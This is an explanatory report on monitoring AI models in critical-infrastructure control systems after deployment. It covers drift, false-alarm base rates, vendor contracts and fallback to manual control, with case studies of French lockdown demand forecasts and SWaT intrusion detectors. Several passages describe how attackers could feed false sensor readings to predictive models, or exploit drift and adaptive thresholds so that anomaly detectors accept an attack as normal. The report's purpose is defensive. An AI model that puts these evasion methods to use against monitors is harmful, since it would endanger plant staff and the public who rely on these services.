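# Monitoring AI in critical infrastructure after deployment, and using operators' feedback to revise cybersecurity requirements

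## AI in infrastructure control systems: the background

Critical infrastructure is the machinery, facilities and information systems behind services that a society cannot easily do without, such as electricity, drinking water, transport and hospitals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the usual legal definition in the United States comes from a 2001 law and covers systems and assets whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists the sixteen sectors that the US government recognises, including dams, chemical plants, financial services and food. CISA coordinates protection across all sixteen. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, so the government often depends on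 their willingness to spend money on security and to report what goes wrong.

Many infrastructure operators now run AI models in or near the systems that control their equipment. Plant engineers have used machine learning for years, but language models and industrial devices with built-in AI are newer. Even if an operator tests a model thoroughly before deployment, the cybersecurity risk can be different a year later because the plant, the software around the model and the attackers have all changed. The officials who write security rules see little of this firsthand, so most of what they can learn about it has to come from operators.

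### Operational technology

Operational technology (OT) means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as valve controllers, turbine software and control-room screens. Office computing, or information technology (IT), handles data. An IT failure usually causes financial loss or a breach of privacy, but an OT failure can also injure people, wreck machinery or pollute a river.

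*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why office IT security practices often do not suit industrial plants. IT components last three to five years and OT components ten to fifteen, sometimes longer. A pump controller installed in 2026 could still be running in 2040, perhaps on an operating system that its maker stopped patching long before. An IT department can install security updates automatically and restart the machines. In OT, the vendor and the company that runs the plant both have to test an update first. Because many industrial processes run continuously, the update then has to wait for an outage, which the company schedules days or weeks ahead. An email can arrive a second late without harm, but many control systems need each response at a predictable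 moment, so a security tool that slows them down is a hazard. Stouffer and colleagues treat any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

Some of these constraints make monitoring harder. Older OT devices often lack the memory for extra security software, and some keep no error logs. A vendor may also withdraw support if a customer installs another firm's software without approval. A company may therefore need new hardware or its vendor's permission before it can monitor an AI model more closely.

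### The Purdue Model

Engineers commonly describe industrial networks with the Purdue Model, an early-1990s scheme from Purdue University that sorts equipment into six levels by function. The AI uses in the table below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that CISA and other US agencies published in December 2025 with counterparts in six other countries.

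| Level | What sits there | An AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators that move valves and switches | Sensor readings supply the training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that run one machine or process | A lightweight model inside the controller flags abnormal readings |
| 2: local supervisory systems | Software and screens for supervising one process | A model detects early signs of equipment trouble and alerts staff |
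| 3: site-wide supervisory systems | Plant-wide management systems and historians, which are databases of past measurements | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers, email, corporate data centres | A language model or AI agent helps with business workflows, sometimes using data exported from the plant |

Predictive models, which learn from past measurements to forecast values or detect unusual ones, are typically used at Levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate text in response to a prompt, are typically used at Levels 4 and 5, partly because they can produce plausible but false answers. CISA and its partners advise that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

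The most important boundary for security is between Levels 3 and 4, where plant systems meet office systems. In *The Purdue Model*, an introduction for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Mathezer points out that equipment at lower levels has more direct access to the physical process and fewer protections of its own, so it relies on the barriers above it. Companies once kept plant and office systems entirely separate, but demand for plant data has led most of them to connect the two through firewalls and a buffer network. The model was never intended as a security design, and cloud services can bypass its levels, so a sensor at Level 0 may send readings straight to a vendor's data centre. At an industry conference in 2019, one panellist declared the model dead because of this. His opponent conceded that the network layout was probably obsolete but defended the layers as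 a way of seeing how the parts fit together, which is still a good reason to use them.

The division of labour between predictive and language models describes common practice, but that practice is changing. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) reports that early adopters are putting AI into the control loop, the repeating cycle in which a sensor takes a reading, a controller decides and an actuator responds. He adds that some companies are exploring AI agents, programs that can start actions on their own, at battery, solar and wind farms. Lee heads Dragos, a firm that sells OT security monitoring, and he gives no count of such installations. His account is therefore decent evidence of a trend, but not of its size.

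### Who is involved

Suppose a town's water utility buys pump controllers with a built-in AI model that flags abnormal readings, whether the cause is a failing bearing or an intruder's tampering. The developer built the model, the vendor sells the controllers, and an integrator connects them to the utility's existing network. The utility is the infrastructure operator, meaning that it owns or runs the service. A regulator sets rules for the utility and can enforce them. One company may fill two of these roles, as when a vendor develops its own model.

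The trade uses the word "operator" in two senses. The December 2025 guidance uses it for organisations in the phrase "owners and operators", and for people at a console in its warning about operator fatigue. From here on, "operator" always means the organisation, and the people who watch and run the process are called control-room staff.

Under ISA/IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control security, the "asset owner", which is also the operator, is ultimately accountable for running the system securely. According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, however, the operator needs its suppliers and service providers to put the protections in place. A water utility is therefore accountable for a model that it did not build and probably cannot inspect. For this reason, CISA and its partners urge operators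 to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose the AI features in their products. They also want vendors to notify customers if they find signs that a model can give improper advice.

### What changes after installation

In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) summarises its three categories of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design and implementation. These categories describe how harm can arise, but not why a system that was acceptable when installed might later become unacceptable. To understand that, it helps to consider the physical process, the AI system and the attacker separately.

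The physical process changes whenever a plant replaces equipment, changes its methods or has to meet a different demand. If the water utility installs faster pumps, a model trained on the old ones may classify their normal vibration as abnormal. This loss of accuracy, called drift, occurs because current data no longer resemble the training data. Drift becomes a security problem because control-room staff who see twenty false alarms a day get used to dismissing them, and may also dismiss a real alarm caused by an intruder.

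The AI system and its connections change too, often at the vendor's initiative. Some OT devices now come with AI that may need an internet connection to function, and CISA and its partners warn that operators may not be able to see which functions make outside connections. Suppose the pump vendor sends an update that adds a cloud diagnosis service. The model may well become more accurate, but a Level 1 controller now has an internet link that nobody examined when the utility approved the purchase, and tracking the model's accuracy would not reveal it. Mathezer advises against any internet access below Level 4 and recommends a separate, restricted network zone for devices that need the cloud.

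According to Lee, several groups have moved on to mapping control loops inside industrial networks, copying configuration files and alarm data until they understand a process well enough to disrupt it. In December 2025, a group that Dragos calls ELECTRUM attacked small-scale energy installations in Poland, including the systems that manage renewable generation. A wind-farm company in another country could have had considerably more reason to worry about an attack in January 2026 than in November 2025, even if its equipment had not changed.

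### Testing, monitoring and continuous assessment

Operators test a system before deployment to determine whether it is fit to install. The December 2025 guidance recommends testing first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems that do not serve the public, and only then in production. These tests are essential in OT, where mistakes are dangerous and slow to correct, but they can cover only the plant, software version and attack methods that the testers know about at the time.

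Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system once it is at least partly in operation. Continuous assessment means repeatedly judging, from monitoring and new tests, whether the system is still acceptably secure. For example, a utility might find through monitoring that a model's alarms are increasing, then assess whether to retrain the model, disconnect it or accept the alarms.

The pump examples show why measurement alone is not enough. A record of the model's alerts can reveal drift if someone checks the pumps to establish what actually happened. It won't reveal the new internet link, which the utility can detect only by also monitoring its network. Mathezer notes that control networks are fairly static, so a company can record a baseline of normal traffic and look for departures from it; an unfamiliar connection to a vendor's cloud would stand out. No instrument inside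 the water utility would have registered the attack in Poland, so the utility has to learn about it from outside and then test its own defences against the new method. Lee asks companies to apply to AI the same "testing, validation and continuous assessment rigour" they have historically applied to control systems. Continuous assessment is the most expensive of these because it has no end date.

### Guidance and requirements

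Very little of the advice described so far is binding. Guidance is official advice that operators may follow or ignore, while a requirement is an obligation that an authority can enforce. The December 2025 document includes a disclaimer that it imposes no requirements and that all action under it is voluntary. NIST's handbook is also voluntary for organisations outside government. Technical standards such as the ISA/IEC 62443 series also contain "requirements", but these bind a company only where a law, a regulator or a contract adopts them.

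Guidance can also turn into a requirement. After the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the US Transportation Security Administration directed pipeline companies to assess their practices against its guidelines and report any gaps to the agency. The companies then had a legal reason to care about the exact wording of the guidelines, and a reason to object where it did not fit their equipment.

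### The feedback loop

Operator feedback is whatever infrastructure operators report about a system or a rule in use, including incidents, near misses, measurements, costs and objections. For feedback to improve a requirement, someone must observe a problem, report it, combine the report with others, revise the rule, and check whether the revision worked.

Observation depends on the monitoring just described. If the water utility keeps no baseline of its network traffic, nobody will notice the vendor's new internet link or be able to report it.

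Companies have poor incentives to report incidents. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal efforts rely on them to report quickly even when this could damage their reputation or bring legal and regulatory consequences. A utility that tells only its vendor may get the problem fixed at its own site while the vendor's other customers keep the same link.

Pooling reports from different utilities can reveal a pattern. If ten utilities each report one unexplained connection, for example, the reports together may point to a single product. In the United States, Information Sharing and Analysis Centers do much of this pooling. They are sector bodies that collect and circulate information about risks. Companies speak more freely when the discussion is confidential. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended the arrangements that had supported confidential talks between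 companies and agencies since 2006. According to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, a replacement was under consideration in early 2026.

Rules written by consensus are slow to revise. The ISA/IEC 62443 series has a five-year update cycle, but in June 2025 the published part on system-level security requirements still dated from 2013. Guidance can change faster. *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (Zupan, 2024), an article for the water sector's information-sharing centre, reports that the Department of Homeland Security intends its AI framework as a "living document" that changes with the industry. However, operators are free to ignore the framework and any revisions to it.

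After revising a requirement, a regulator needs to go back to the operators to check its effects. Suppose the regulator responds to the pump reports by requiring utilities to approve every new outside connection in advance. It would then need to find out whether unapproved connections have become rarer and whether utilities have begun to put off security updates to avoid the paperwork, because it could learn neither from the number of compliant utilities.

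## A generator maintenance model: what operators are asked to monitor

What operators can report depends on what they monitor, and the December 2025 guidance is fairly specific about what they should monitor. CISA and its partners, with contributions from BP and several technology firms, describe a fictional organisation that is considering using AI to predict generator failures. They also list the checks that staff should run on a predictive maintenance model once it is in operation. Together, the two passages show fairly clearly what kind of monitoring the officials have in mind, although the fictional case leaves out the risks that matter most for security.

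### The fictional assessment

The organisation in the example loses too much time and money when industrial generators fail. It wants a model that detects a potential failure 30 days in advance, so the operations team can schedule an outage and maintenance staff can repair the generator before it breaks. The model needs past sensor readings and maintenance records, and it has to process large amounts of plant data in near real time.

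CISA and its partners attach safety and security conditions. The organisation must protect the collected data in storage and on the network, and log every access or change. Data collection may use at most 80% of the network's bandwidth, presumably so that control messages still arrive on time. False alarms must be rare, and each alarm must give staff enough context to act on it.

The project counts as a success if it cuts downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and improves overall equipment effectiveness, a standard score for how productively machinery runs, by 10%. These are sensible business targets but poor measures of security. They do not measure the share of failures that the model detects. If the model stopped issuing warnings, staff would replace fewer parts and maintenance costs would fall, as would downtime in a year when no generator happened to fail.

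### Missed failures and false readings

The only risk in the assessment is that a poor prediction could lead staff to replace equipment too early, which wastes a part and some labour. A missed failure is usually worse, because the generator breaks down without the 30 days' notice and may injure someone or cut off a service. It is worse still if the operator has cut back routine inspections because it trusts the model. The worked example leaves out missed failures, but elsewhere in the guidance CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety problems that the AI misses.

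The example also does not consider an attacker. Someone who wants to wreck a generator may not need to touch its controls if they can make a failing machine look healthy. Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019), in *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning enabled Predictive Analytics*, used simulated jet-engine data to show that false readings from three of 21 sensors could mislead predictive models in this way. An attacker could also trigger warnings about sound machines until staff take them out of service. Even the premature replacement in the assessment could therefore be the result of an attack, and staff could not tell from the maintenance record alone whether it was an attack or an honest error.

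### The monitoring measures

The model in the guidance's monitoring example receives plant data and recommends when to take equipment out of service, but it cannot send commands. The risk it poses can change if the physical process, the AI system or the attacker changes. The table shows what each check could reveal about each of these. CISA and its partners do not sort the checks this way, so the entries are inferences from how the checks work.

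| Measure | Physical process | AI system and its connections | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI components | Nothing | Components that nobody approved | Little, unless the intruder adds a component |
| Input and output logs | Readings that shift after a change of equipment | Different outputs from the same inputs | Evidence for tracing false readings afterwards |
| Safe operating bounds | Large changes | Updates that produce extreme outputs | Crude manipulation only |
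| Outlier detection on predictions | Sudden changes | Sudden changes | Little, if the false predictions look ordinary |
| Separate identity for the AI | Nothing | A model that starts using new systems | Misuse of the model's account |
| Red teaming | Nothing | Weaknesses that an update introduced | Whether a known method works at this site |
| One-way transfer, with network monitoring | Nothing | New connections | Attempts to reach the plant through the AI |

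The inventory should cover every AI component and every component that relies on one. For the generator model, the inventory might include the scheduling software that turns the model's predictions into work orders. Without it, staff may not know what to log or what else stops working if they disconnect the model.

Input and output logs are the most versatile of these measures. If an operator fits new bearings that run hotter than the old ones, the logged temperatures will rise, and staff can ask whether the model was trained on such values. After a software update, staff can run old inputs through the new version and compare its outputs with the logged ones. Staff need a second source of evidence to detect a false reading. CISA and its partners suggest training them to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses.

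Where the operator keeps the logs also matters, because an intruder who can edit them can hide the intrusion. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA advised organisations on 30 November 2026 to collect their logs on a separate platform protected against tampering. However, the December 2025 guidance warns that attackers can use centralised plant data to plan more precise damage, so they have a reason to steal a complete log of the generator's behaviour.

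Safe operating bounds are limits on what a device may do or report. CISA and its partners also want operators to record a known good state, so staff can tell when to maintain a system or restore it from backup. Fixed limits are easy to check but catch only large departures from normal, and a careful attacker can keep false readings inside them. Operators can move from fixed limits to methods that detect subtler faults as they gain experience.

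The guidance's example uses statistical process control, a technique from factory quality control, to detect outliers. Staff record how much the model's predictions of downtime normally vary, set limits around the average, and investigate any prediction outside them. An outlier might mean that a generator is failing, but a broken sensor, a bad update or an intruder could also cause one. Tools that explain individual predictions might help staff tell these causes apart, though CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether such tools are good enough for OT. Outlier detection is also weak against the attack that matters most here, making a failing generator look healthy, because the model's predictions would then stay within the normal range.

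Giving the AI a separate identity means that the logs record its actions under its own name rather than under an engineer's or shared machine account. For a read-only model this is a simple and strong check, since any attempt by that identity to change a setting is suspicious. It also suits the "zero trust" approach that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has since recommended for OT in defence and national security settings. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, zero trust means assuming that intruders may already be inside the network and continuously verifying users, devices and communications.

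In red teaming, friendly experts attack the system to find its weaknesses. It is the only measure in the table that directly tests a new attack method against the operator's installation, but a red team can try only the methods it knows. CISA and its partners therefore want operators to keep updating their lists of possible attacks, including attempts to corrupt a model's training data.

One-way transfer is more a barrier than a form of monitoring. The plant pushes data out to a staging area, and the model reads it there without a lasting connection back into the plant. NSA (2025), which the NSA helped to write, lists this separation among the key mitigations "where appropriate". With this separation, an intruder who takes over the model can mislead staff but cannot reach the generator through it. The barrier also makes network monitoring easier, because any inbound connection from the AI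 system is a clear anomaly.

Many real installations are not read-only like the example. *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 37% of organisations in the SANS Institute's 2026 survey had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of these deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents did not know whether another 26% could. Such a system typically involves an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and none of them documents whether the combination can send commands. Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, recommends placing checks between the AI and the controller to reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value can change, flag anything outside the normal range and require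 a person to approve safety-related changes. An operator that does not know whether its model is read-only should probably find out before spending money on anything else in the table.

### Why most alarms can be false

CISA and its partners ask operators to understand how a model's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones. An invented example shows why. An operator has 50 generators, and a model scores each one daily, for a total of 18,250 scores a year. The model raises a false alarm on 1% of its scores for healthy generators. Two generators fail each year, and the model catches 90% of failures, raising one alert for each failure it catches.

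Nearly all of the 18,250 scores concern healthy machines, so the model produces about 180 false alarms a year, or one every other day. It produces 1.8 real alerts a year on average (90% of two), or roughly one every seven months. About one alert in 100 is therefore real. If each check takes half a day, staff spend about 90 working days a year investigating healthy generators.

Better detection would barely help, because even a model that caught every failure would produce two real alerts among the same 180 false ones. To make half of the alerts real, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.01%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that looks for intruders in computer systems, and concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is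 the limiting factor. An operator that watches its AI model with automatic intrusion alarms can therefore get mostly false alerts from both the model and the alarms.

The result depends on how one counts alerts. If the model repeated its warning on each of the 30 days before a failure it caught, it would produce 54 real alerts a year, and nearly a quarter of all alerts would be real. False alarms can also come in runs that staff may need to investigate only once, as when one faulty sensor sets off the same alarm for a week. Even so, the fictional assessment's condition that false alarms be "rare" needs a number, because a vendor could honestly describe a 1% false-positive rate as rare and still deliver a system whose alerts are almost all wrong.

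### How long a decline takes to notice

Suppose now that the model gets worse and catches only 70% of failures instead of 90%, whether through drift, a bad update or tampering. The operator sees more missed failures, but it has to decide whether they reflect a real decline or bad luck. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in an online statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of cases needed to detect a change in a proportion. In this second invented example, the operator uses a two-sided 5% test, meaning that it accepts a 5% chance of announcing a change in either direction when there is none. It also wants 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the decline if it is real. Using the normal approximation, the calculation is:

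N ≥ [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ 0.2]² ≈ 23.7

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% that the operator chose. The square roots reflect how much results vary by chance when the model catches 90% or 70% of failures, and 0.2 is the size of the decline. The operator needs about 24 failures, which takes 12 years at two a year, about as long as many OT components last. The approximation is rough for so few cases, and a correction on the same NIST page raises the requirement to about 29 failures.

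The twelve-year estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that the model caught 90% of failures at the start, that one failure does not affect the chance of catching the next, and that the operator tests for a decline only once, at the end. It also assumes that nobody changes the model in the meantime. But CISA and its partners advise operators to keep refining their models with new plant data, and each new version may have a different detection rate, so the operator would have to restart the count.

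It is also hard to tell whether an alert was correct once staff have acted on it. If they replace a part and the generator does not fail, nobody learns whether it would have failed with the old part. The operator can count the case as a caught failure only if someone examines the old part and finds the fault. Otherwise, the records will contain the model's misses but few of its successes.

### What pooling gains and loses

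If 12 similar operators used the same model and combined their results, they would see 24 failures a year and could detect the decline in one year instead of 12. This is a strong reason to share operating data, especially since a single operator could do little to collect failure data faster.

Pooling works less well when the operators are not similar. Suppose the detection rate falls from 90% to 30% at one of the 12 operators, perhaps because it changed its equipment, and stays at 90% at the others. The pooled rate falls only to 85%. By the same formula, the group would need about 316 failures to detect that drop, which would take 13 years. The affected operator would go from one missed failure every five years to about three every two years, and would probably notice much sooner on its own. Pooled records therefore need to show which site, equipment and software version each result came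 from, or the average can hide a serious local problem.

Real data are harder to combine than this. Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich (2024), in *CARE to Compare*, assembled 89 years' worth of operating data from 36 wind turbines at three wind farms, including 44 labelled periods of abnormal behaviour that led up to faults. The researchers tried to include as many faults as possible, so 44 is a small number, and it does not show how often faults normally occur. The farms also recorded different sets of features (separate columns, mostly sensor measurements), with 86 at one farm, 257 at another and 957 at the third. A method that relies on all 957 may lack the inputs it needs at the first farm.

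To protect confidentiality, Gück and colleagues also had to withhold the turbine type and location for two of the farms. They shifted the dates by a random number of years, which preserved the seasons but scrambled the order of events. This loss of information is acceptable for comparing fault-detection methods, which was their purpose, but it would be serious for security, because nobody could use such records to see that faults at two farms followed the same vendor update.

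Their records of what happened were also imperfect. At the farm without these restrictions, the fault logbook recorded only when each fault began, so the researchers had to work out from the sensor data when the turbine had started to behave abnormally. An operator checking whether its model gives 30 days' warning would have to do the same, because a model cannot detect a problem before it shows in the data.

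### What operators should demand of vendors

A vendor with hundreds of customers may have the pooled experience that each of them lacks, so the notices of improper AI behaviour that the guidance asks for are especially valuable. Ordinary disclosure of software vulnerabilities would not cover all such behaviour. If a model misjudges a new type of bearing, for example, there may be no coding error to fix.

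CISA and its partners also want vendors to supply a software bill of materials (a list of the components in a product) and to explain where the AI models come from and who hosts them. An operator can search this list when researchers find a flaw in a widely used component. However, the guidance sets the same minimum contents for an AI product's list as for any other software's, so a vendor could meet the minimum without describing a model's training data. A G7 working group has discussed additional entries for AI.

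Operators should also ask whether a product can run on their own premises or without a constant internet connection, and set rules on how the vendor may use their data. Refusing to share plant data protects an operator's secrets, but it also makes the vendor less likely to notice that the model has begun to fail. A reasonable compromise might be to share the outcomes of alerts, such as whether staff found a fault, and keep the raw sensor data on site.

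Finally, the contract should say when AI features can be switched off, and give the operator control of the switch. Vendors can refuse these terms. A large power company may be able to insist on them, but a small water utility may have to accept the vendor's standard contract or buy something else.

### Falling back to non-AI control

Switching off an AI feature is safe only if something else can take over its function. CISA and its partners tell operators to make sure that every AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also want operators to set thresholds for reverting, such as when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety standards. Staff should know how to bypass or replace the AI, and the operator's safety procedures and incident response plans should cover both.

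The fallback for the generator could simply be servicing at fixed intervals, with ordinary alarms for temperature and vibration. Choosing when to revert to it is harder. The operator in the invented example might wait more than a decade for evidence that detection had fallen below 80%, so a better rule would use signs that appear quickly, such as missing sensor data, different answers to old inputs after an update, or an attempt by the model's account to change a setting. None of these proves that detection has declined, but a week of scheduled maintenance is a small enough burden that the operator does not need proof.

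Where AI helps to run the process, reverting is much harder. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to an OT security coalition that The IT Nerd (2026) cites in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. The figure covers manual operation in general, and many plants that lost an AI model could still use conventional automation. But CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills, so an operator that has never rehearsed the fallback should not assume that it will work.

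## Demand forecasts and intrusion detectors: how a deployed model loses accuracy

The generator model whose detection rate fell from 90% to 70% was an invented example, but researchers have measured real losses of accuracy. Two of the clearest cases are electricity demand forecasts during the 2020 lockdowns and attack-detection software at a water-treatment plant. The forecasters could see their errors almost at once, because meters record how much electricity people use. Staff who rely on an attack detector rarely have such a check, so a similar loss of accuracy is much more dangerous for them.

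### French electricity demand in lockdown

Power companies need accurate demand forecasts because they can store little electricity and must plan production in advance. Électricité de France (EDF), France's main electricity provider, relies mainly on a generalised additive model, which adds up separate effects for temperature, time of year, type of day and recent demand.

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, trained a model of this kind on half-hourly national consumption from January 2012 to August 2019. They tested it on the months before the lockdown, the lockdown's first month, and the period from mid-April to early June 2020. The table gives the average gap between forecast and actual demand, as a percentage of actual demand.

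| Model | 1 Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Adaptive model | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Adaptive model, lockdown date marked | not applicable | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted combination of 12 models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The standard model's error more than tripled in the first month. It had learned how demand differs between working days and weekends, but under lockdown demand every day was much like a Saturday's. According to Obst and colleagues, experts had to correct the forecasts by hand during the first few weeks.

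The adaptive model in the table uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as new observations arrive. After each observation, it adjusts the weight of every effect in the standard model. A filter that adjusts quickly copes better with sudden changes but is less stable in ordinary times. The researchers therefore marked the start of the lockdown as a break, which made the filter treat its old weights as highly uncertain and revise them faster. A slower version of the filter had an error of 4.81% in the first month, hardly better than the standard model. Marking the break cut this to 2.79%, so much of the improvement depended on a person knowing that something had changed and when.

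Italy had locked down a week before France, so the researchers also corrected the French model with what they had learned from Italian demand. On the first two days of the French lockdown, this cut the typical error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and by the last test period the correction had made the forecasts about twice as bad as the standard model's.

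Even the best combination had roughly twice its normal error in the first month, though the error was close to normal afterwards. The researchers used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so a live system would probably have done somewhat worse.

### Changed inputs and changed relations

Researchers often use "drift" for both the change in the data and the resulting loss of accuracy. They distinguish two kinds of change in the data. Let x be a model's inputs, such as sensor readings, and y the outcome it predicts. P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) describes how likely each outcome is for a given input. The numbers 1 and 2 stand for an earlier and a later time.

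If the inputs change, then:

P₁(x) ≠ P₂(x)

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses the term "covariate drift" for a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, and gives the example of a business whose customers change over time. At a water utility, summer water temperatures might be higher than any in the model's training data.

If the relation between input and outcome changes, then:

P₁(y|x) ≠ P₂(y|x)

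*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of the field, calls this real drift. For example, on the first day of the French lockdown, the calendar and the weather were ordinary, but people used much less electricity than usual for such a day. From the next day the inputs changed as well, because the model also used the previous day's demand.

Monitoring the inputs alone can completely miss a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose the water utility's pumps vibrate strongly on 10% of days, and a seal leaks soon after 2% of those days. The utility then switches to a cheaper seal, which leaks after 6% of them. The pumps still vibrate strongly on 10% of days, so the vibration readings look the same as before, but the model now underestimates the risk of a leak by a factor of three. The utility can find this out only by comparing predictions with actual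 leaks. More sophisticated statistics do not remove the problem. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) proposes a way to detect drift without recorded outcomes, but the method can find only changes that involve P(x).

Monitoring inputs is still useful because true outcomes often arrive late. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) treats a change in the inputs as a possible early sign that the relation between inputs and outcomes is changing too. The sign isn't conclusive, since a model may handle unfamiliar inputs well.

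### How a detector learns normal behaviour

Few industrial plants have enough recorded attacks to train a model on, so many intrusion detectors learn only what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when the plant departs from it. Researchers often test these detectors on data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working treatment plant built for security research. The dataset records 25 sensors and 26 actuators every second for 11 days. The plant ran normally for the first seven days, and the experimenters carried out 36 attacks during the last four. In one attack, they opened a valve for 15 minutes to make a tank overflow.

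The intrusion detector DAICS (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020), for example, uses a neural network that takes 60 seconds of data and predicts the sensor readings a little under a minute later. If the gap between prediction and reading stays above a threshold for 30 seconds, the detector raises an alarm. For pumps and valves, it uses a list of the 146 combinations of settings that occurred in normal operation and raises an alarm for any other combination.

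A detector of this kind is very sensitive to changes in P(x), because it relies only on whether an input is unusual. Normal behaviour at SWaT shifted within the 11 days. One sensor, which measures the water's electrical conductivity, read between 251 and 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training data and between 168 and 267 in the test data. A backup pump that had stayed in one state throughout training later entered a second state that was equally normal. A detector trained on the first week could flag both changes, even though neither was an attack.

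### False alarms after a shift

DAICS produced 1,251 false alarms on the four days of test data when its model was left as trained. Abdelaty and colleagues then had the software adjust the relevant part of the network whenever a technician judged an alarm to be false, which took less than half a second each time. The number of false alarms fell to 645, or 6.6 an hour, and the detector caught 33 of the 36 attacks. These results assume that the technician always judges correctly, but if a technician dismisses a real attack, the detector learns to accept it.

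Detectors have changed since these 2020 results, but the problem remains. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, compared five detectors on SWaT and two other industrial datasets. They converted each detector's errors into a common score and set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of the normal training data would exceed it. On the later SWaT data, four of the five flagged 78% to 80% of normal readings. Control-room staff would have to ignore or switch off such a detector. The fifth, GeCo, which derives explicit models of the process from normal operation, flagged only 1.3%. An operator therefore cannot predict the amount of drift from the plant's history alone, because it also depends on the detector.

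False alarms can rise because a detector's alarm threshold no longer suits the plant, even if the model still ranks readings fairly well. The unadapted detector in *CANDI* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2026) is an example. On SWaT, it scored an attack reading higher than a normal one 83% of the time, and adaptation raised this only to 89%. At a strict alarm threshold, however, adaptation raised the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attack readings caught, from 0.29 to 0.75.

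### What quieter alarms cost

Operators can sometimes fix a stale threshold by changing it. DAICS can wait before it reports an alarm, which filters out brief disturbances. On this dataset, a five-second wait reduced the false alarms technicians had to handle from 6.6 to about two an hour, and the detector still caught 33 attacks. A 20-second wait reduced them to about one an hour, but the detector caught only 28 attacks. An operator needs recorded attacks to test how long the detector can wait without missing more attacks.

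Shi and colleagues tried two automatic remedies on SWaT. The first reset the threshold using the scores from the previous 12 hours. The second also recalculated the baseline used to compute those scores, but paused when alarms became too frequent. Each cell in the table below gives the share of attack readings flagged, then the share of normal readings flagged.

| Detector | Original threshold | Recent threshold | Recent threshold and baseline |
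|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93% / 80% | 16% / 10% | 35% / 1% |
| FuSAGNet | 95% / 79% | 20% / 2% | 71% / 1% |
| TranAD | 93% / 78% | 1% / 2% | 7% / 2% |
| NSIBF | 94% / 80% | 71% / 3% | 40% / 5% |
| GeCo | 69% / 1% | 16% / 1% | 5% / 1% |

The first four detectors' high detection rates under the original threshold mean little, since a detector that flags nearly everything will also flag most attacks. A new threshold was clearly the right remedy for NSIBF, and a new baseline was the right one for FuSAGNet. GeCo's result is worrying because it had few false alarms to begin with, and updating it removed almost none of them but cut the share of attack readings it flagged from 69% to 16% or less.

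The main reason is probably one very long attack. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports that it lasted 598 minutes, while every other attack in the dataset lasted less than 30. After several hours, the attack filled most of the previous 12 hours of data, so the updated detector treated it as normal. The pause during frequent alarms was meant to prevent this, and it worked for FuSAGNet but not for TranAD. Because this attack makes up roughly two-thirds of all the attack readings, the percentages exaggerate how many separate attacks the detectors missed, but a long, undisturbed attack is the kind an operator would most want to catch.

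### Telling drift from an attack

A shift in normal behaviour also lets more false readings pass as normal. A conductivity reading of 200 is plainly abnormal compared with SWaT's first week but ordinary in the later data, so a detector that has adapted correctly should accept it. If an intruder then reports a false value of 200, that sensor alone gives no reason for suspicion. A better algorithm for the single sensor would not solve this problem, because it results from updating the detector accurately.

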